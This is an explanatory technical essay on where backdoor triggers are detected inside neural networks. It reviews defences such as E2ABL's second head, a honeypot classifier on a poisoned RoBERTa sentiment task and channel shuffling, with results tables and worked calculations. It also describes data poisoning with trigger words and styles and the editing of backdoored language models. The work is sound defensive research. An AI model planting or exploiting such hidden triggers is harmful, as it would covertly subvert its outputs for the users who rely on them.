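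For the question of what the layers retain, the exact detection rates matter less than where in the network the changes occur, which the choice of images could also affect. Jebreel and colleagues located the critical layer in networks with 10 or 43 classes. In the ResNet-50 that Alain and Bengio probed, which had 1,000 classes, the classes continued to separate up to the last block. The critical layer of such a network could be much closer to the output, or the gap could be too small to be useful. The finding that deep layers can keep the true class is less vulnerable to these doubts, because a few clear cases are enough to refute the idea that only shallow layers do. However, tests on small images can't show how often this happens in large networks.

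## Whether shallow layers already register the trigger

In a network with a working backdoor, the final label depends on the trigger, so the shallow layers must hold some trace of it by the data processing inequality. That trace may be hard to read. Classifiers trained only on clean images can't be used to measure how hard, because they aren't trained to link the trigger to the target label. Other experiments use shallow classifiers trained on triggered examples or disturb the layers themselves.

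### A shallow classifier trained on triggered images

*End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes E2ABL, a defence for someone who controls the training but can't trust the training images. E2ABL adds an internal classifier, called the second head, at the end of the second of a ResNet-34's four stages. The second head has two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and is meant to learn the backdoor so that the main classifier doesn't.

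The method works as follows:

1. The second head trains on the whole set for two passes, using the labels as they came.
2. E2ABL scores each image by how quickly its loss falls:

Δℓ = Σ (L_i − L_(i−1)) / (i − 1)²

Here L_i is the image's loss in pass i, and the sum starts at i = 2. The first change in loss has a weight of 1, the second 1/4 and the third 1/9. If a triggered image has losses of 2.3, 0.2 and 0.1, its score is −2.1 − 0.025 ≈ −2.1. A clean image with losses of 2.3, 1.8 and 1.4 scores −0.5 − 0.1 = −0.6.

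3. The 20 percent of images with the steepest falls form a suspect set. The second head continues to train on these, and the main classifier trains on the other 80 percent.
4. E2ABL treats the top 1 percent as triggered and takes the second head's most common label for them as the target class. It gives each of these images the main classifier's most probable label other than the target class, then adds them to the main classifier's training images.

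E2ABL repeats steps 2 to 4 after every pass and discards the second head at the end. In the CIFAR-10 tests, 10 percent of the training images carried a trigger. If the top 1 percent were chosen at random, 10 percent of those images would therefore carry a trigger, and a random suspect set would contain 20 percent of all the triggered images.

| Attack (CIFAR-10) | Top 1% that carry a trigger | Triggered images in the suspect set | True class recovered | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, E2ABL |
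|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.8% | 100% | 84% | 100% | 0.2% |
| Blended | 98.4% | 99.6% | 76% | 100% | 9% |
| Dynamic (a different pattern for each image) | 95.2% | 94.4% | 89% | 100% | 12% |
| Composite (a mixture of ordinary features) | 96.4% | 91.6% | 77% | 89% | 26% |
| SIG (a wave pattern, with labels left correct) | 99.6% | 100% | 0% | 99% | 0.3% |

SIG scores zero because its triggered images really belong to the target class, the one label the relabelling rule forbids. Over all nine attacks, the average success rate fell from 98.6 to 5.8 percent, while accuracy on clean images rose from 85.6 to 86.1 percent. On the GTSRB traffic signs, the average success rate over five attacks fell from 99.3 to 4.6 percent.

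The second head is "shallow" only in a loose sense. It branches off at the end of the second stage, after 15 of the 33 convolutions on a ResNet-34's main path, and adds two more. Receptive fields at that depth are already wider than a CIFAR-10 image. But the head could still catch most triggered images when Jiang and colleagues moved it to the end of the first stage, after seven convolutions. The average attack success rate rose by only 1.5 percentage points, with the largest rise, 3.2 points, for the attack that draws a different pattern on each image. Moving the head deeper lowered clean accuracy, by about 5 points after the third stage and 9 after the fourth. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the shared layers then learned too much about the trigger and too little about the objects.

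These results show that a network needs only a few layers to learn a trigger. They are weaker evidence about what the shallow layers of an ordinary backdoored network contain, because the second head trains alongside the main classifier and shares its early layers, which can adapt to the trigger. In a control experiment, Jiang and colleagues replaced the second head with a separate small network. The defence worked almost as well, with an attack success rate 1.1 points higher and practically the same clean accuracy. The small network shared no layers with the main one, so its success depended on the trigger being easy to learn and not on anything the main network had computed.

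Jiang and colleagues observed that, in ordinary backdoored networks, several channels in the shallow layers produce specific features for nearly every triggered image, even when each image has its own pattern, and that the deep layers amplify these features until the network predicts the target class. They give no measurements for this, but it fits Orion's heat maps, in which both the object and the trigger influenced the shallow predictions. Fu, Veldanda and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Backdoors in Neural Networks Using Novel Feature-Based Anomaly Detection*, built a detector on the similar idea that the feature-extraction layers learn to recognise the trigger and the classification layers after them learn to respond with the wrong label.

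*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes in its classification a type of backdoor whose effects are distributed across layers and filters. For such a backdoor, there may be no single layer at which the network detects the trigger. Researchers have also built backdoors that act in shallow layers, so the effect commonly appears late in the network but doesn't have to.

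### A honeypot in a language network

Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) provide evidence for text in *Setting the Trap*. They froze RoBERTa, a 12-layer language network, so that its layers could not adapt, and trained a small classifier on one layer at a time to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In 5 percent of the sentences, they had inserted the meaningless word "bb" or rewritten the text in the style of the Bible, and changed the label to the target class.

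With features from the first few layers, the classifier's loss became extremely low on triggered sentences but stayed much higher on clean ones. When the trigger was an inserted word, the classifier fitted the triggered sentences within 300 training steps. RoBERTa's frozen weights came from ordinary training on text, so its shallow layers held the trigger in a usable form without any backdoor training. However, unlike a linear probe, the classifier contained a full transformer layer of its own, which could have helped it recognise a biblical style.

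Tang and colleagues then used this difference to build a defence. They attach a "honeypot" classifier to layer 1 and train it with a loss that gives more weight to examples it already classifies easily. They don't train the main classifier on any sentence for which the honeypot's loss is less than a tenth of the main classifier's recent average. On the film reviews, this reduced the attack success rate from 100 percent to 7 percent for the inserted word, 8 percent for an inserted sentence, 21 percent for the biblical style and 23 percent for changes in syntax. Accuracy on clean sentences fell by no more than about two points.

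The honeypot worked well at any layer from 0 to 3, keeping the attack success rate for the inserted word below 10 percent, but became less effective from layer 4 to layer 6. The defence depends on triggered sentences being much easier to classify than clean ones, and this contrast shrinks as the layers begin to represent what the sentences mean. Tang and colleagues give a similar explanation. The decline therefore doesn't mean that the trigger is harder to read in the middle layers.

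### Early in training and early in the network

Both defences rely on networks fitting triggered examples sooner than clean ones. *Attacking Neural Networks with Neural Networks* (Guan, Sun and colleagues, 2023) calls this early fitting. In E2ABL's test with the Trojan attack, nearly 98 percent of the images it had isolated as triggered after two passes through the data were in fact triggered. E2ABL took almost ten passes to reach a stable set of clean images.

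If a network learns early in training to give triggered images the target class, that does not show which layer's output reveals the trigger. Suppose the last hidden layer has a feature that equals 5 for every triggered image and 0 for every other image, and that the target class, "dog", starts with a probability of 0.1. By the gradient formula for a classifier's weights, each triggered image pushes the weight from this feature to "dog" upwards in proportion to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. With 5,000 triggered images in the training set all pushing this weight upwards, the loss on them soon falls sharply. Clean images of dogs differ from one another, so their pushes partly cancel. The calculation is the same whether the feature came from the first layer or the thirtieth.

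A trigger can also be easy to detect in the first layer but slow to learn. The first filters can detect a white square as easily when it appears on 20 training images as when it appears on 5,000, but with only 20 the network has far fewer examples from which to learn which label goes with it.

Guan and colleagues attribute early fitting to synchronization, their term for the similarity among triggered examples at different layers of the network. They also found that the degree of early fitting depends on whether shallow or deep layers capture this similarity. Depth therefore affects how quickly the network fits the trigger, but we can't tell from early fitting alone which layers capture the similarity.

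Baldock and colleagues found that networks tend to learn images with a low prediction depth (the layer at which the answer settles) earlier in training. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) use this connection to find spurious features, which predict the label in the training images but have nothing to do with the task. They treat the connection as two separate premises, that early layers learn easy features and that networks learn easy features first during training.

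### Patches that settle the answer in the first layer

In one of their 2023 experiments, Murali and colleagues took small images of handwritten Japanese characters in ten classes and added a white patch, much like a backdoor trigger, to every training image. The patch's position depended on the class. They trained one VGG-16 on these images and another on the originals. The average prediction depth was 1.06 with the patch and 5.25 without it. The network trained with patches had learned to find the patch and almost nothing about the characters. It classified only about 8 percent of the original test images correctly, slightly worse than guessing, while the other network classified about 98 percent correctly.

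Real images can contain such shortcuts too. In a collection of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung had a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. Murali and colleagues trained a 121-layer DenseNet to diagnose collapsed lungs. The average prediction depth was 53.4 in a set where every diseased patient had a drain and 75.3 in a set where none did. The network's AUROC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.74 for those without. After the first pass through the data, the prediction depths already clustered around layers 4, 40 and 88. The clusters at layers 4 and 40 hardly changed afterwards, but the one at layer 88 grew as the network learned harder images.

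The patch also increased usable information for the Japanese characters. The average penalty on the right label, H_V(Y|X), was 0.0585 without the patch and 0.0024 with it. The labels are equally common in both cases, so the gain equals the whole difference.

Whether a network relies on an easy feature depends on how easy the alternative is. Murali and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on pairs of small stacked images, both of which predicted the label, and then tested it with the top image blanked out. Accuracy stayed at 99 percent when the top image had been a photograph of an aeroplane or car and the bottom one was a coat or dress. It fell to 51 percent, about chance, when the top image had been a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easier than clothing.

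The white patch determines the network's answer at the first layer here, while the white square in Kaya and colleagues' VGG-16 did so only in the last 40 percent of the network. The training data partly explain the difference. Here, every training image of a character had a patch that agreed with its true class, so the network never had to recognize the character. In a backdoor attack, most training images are clean, and an image of a cat with the trigger gives the network conflicting evidence.

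The two methods also use different comparison images. Prediction depth uses the nearest training images, which in this experiment also had patches, while TED compares a triggered image only with clean ones. If TED's reference set included triggered images labelled "dog", the nearest neighbours of a triggered cat might include other triggered images much earlier in the network, and its path would look smoother. The depth at which a trigger seems to take over may therefore depend partly on the choice of reference images.

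### What shuffling the deep layers measures

Evidence that a backdoor sits in the deep layers often comes from experiments that examine only those layers. In 2022, Cai, Zhang and colleagues, in *Randomized Channel Shuffling*, proposed that a network encodes a trigger in very few channels but a clean image in many. They define a channel's activation level as the average magnitude of the values in its feature map, and count the channel as activated if this level exceeds 20 percent of the highest in the layer. In the second-to-last layer of one backdoored network, a triggered image strongly activated a single channel, while clean images activated many. The difference was clearer in later layers.

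This measure can easily miss a small trigger in a shallow layer. After two 3 × 3 convolutions, a 5 × 5 square in the corner of a CIFAR-10 image affects 49 of the 1,024 positions in each map. Suppose one filter detects the trigger perfectly, outputting 5 at all 49 positions and 0 everywhere else. Its map then averages only 5 × 49 / 1,024 ≈ 0.24, so it doesn't count as activated if any other map in the layer averages more than about 1.2. In a deep layer, the maps are much smaller and each unit covers most of the image, so a response to the trigger can fill a whole map.

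To detect backdoors, Cai and colleagues shuffle which of a layer's weights apply to which incoming channels. Suppose a unit has weights 2, −1 and 0 for three incoming channels. A clean image that gives 2 in every channel produces 4 − 2 + 0 = 2, whatever the order of the weights. A triggered image that gives 6, 0 and 0 produces 12 before the shuffle, but −6 or 0 if the shuffle assigns a different weight to its one active channel. A signal concentrated in one channel is therefore much more sensitive to the order.

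They shuffle the last n convolutional layers, up to a maximum of four, and measure how far the output of the last convolution moves for each image:

s_n(x) = ‖f(x) − f_n(x)‖₂

Here f is the original network up to that point and f_n is the shuffled one. The method groups the training images by label, computes the standard deviation of s_n within each group for different values of n, and searches for a class whose curve differs from the rest. Across seven combinations of attack, network and dataset, the AUROC for telling backdoored networks from clean ones was between 0.88 and 1.00. Two older detectors scored between 0.31 and 0.71.

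Shuffling more layers made detection worse, because the target class's curve merged with the others. The shallower layers could still play a role in the backdoor, since every version of the experiment shuffled the last layers too, and shuffling many layers also scrambles the features of ordinary images. The measurement always came from the last convolution, so a network that detected the trigger in its second layer and carried the result forward in one channel could produce the same curves as one that detected it near the end. The experiment shows what form the trigger takes close to the output, where it can change the label, but not where the network first detects it. Finding that out would require shuffling single layers, including shallow ones, and comparing the effects on attack success and clean accuracy.

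In a second experiment, Cai and colleagues trained backdoored networks for five more passes over a tenth of the training set, with a new random shuffle at every step. A ResNet-20's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 91 to 16 percent, but the attack success rate stayed at 100 percent. With the WaNet warping trigger, a ResNet-18 ended at chance on clean images but still assigned 98 percent of triggered images to the target class. So a network can keep responding to the trigger after losing nearly all its ability to recognise objects.

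### The missing test

No published study appears to have carried out the most direct test on a convolutional network, which is to train a probe to detect the trigger itself at each layer of a backdoored network and a clean one. Tang and colleagues came closest, with a frozen language network that had never seen the trigger. For images, the experiment could run like this:

1. Train two networks of the same design from the same starting weights, one on clean images and the other on a set that includes triggered ones. Freeze both.
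2. Take new photographs from every class and add the trigger to a copy of each.
3. At each layer, shrink the feature maps to 4 × 4 and fit a linear probe that separates the copies from the originals. Keep both versions of a photograph together, either in the probe's training set or in its test set.
4. Compare the two networks' curves of probe accuracy against depth.

The clean network's curve shows how readable the trigger is after ordinary training, and any gap between the curves is due to the backdoor. With a white square, both networks would probably score close to 100 percent in the first layers, because even a weighted sum of the corner pixels can detect it. A gap would open only where the clean network no longer retains the corner's brightness. A warped image would be a better test, because no single pixel reveals the warping. The first layer at which the backdoored network scored higher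 would show where its detector begins. A second probe, for a warp that neither network had trained on, would check that the detector was specific to the trigger.

A readable trigger may still have no influence on the label, so a further step is to remove it and see whether the attack fails. If the probe computes w · h + b from a layer's features h, and a positive result means "trigger", the experimenter can move the features to the probe's boundary:

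h′ = h − ((w · h + b) / ‖w‖²) w

In the earlier example with three features, a cat with the square gave (3, 0, 5), and the scores were 7 for "dog" and 3 for "cat". A probe with w = (0, 0, 1) and b = −2.5 would change the features to (3, 0, 2.5). The score for "dog" would then be −3 + 2 × 2.5 = 2, so the answer would return to "cat". If the answer remained "dog" in a real network, the later layers would be using some other trace of the trigger.

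Lamparth and Reuel (2023) did related interventions on language networks in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, replacing parts of backdoored networks with simplified matrices. The backdoor depended most on the first step, which turns words into numbers, and on the small fully connected networks inside the early layers. By changing such parts, they could remove, insert and modify backdoors. The result may not carry over to photographs, since a trigger word is already a separate item in the input, whereas a convolutional network has to combine many pixels to detect a warp or a faint pattern.
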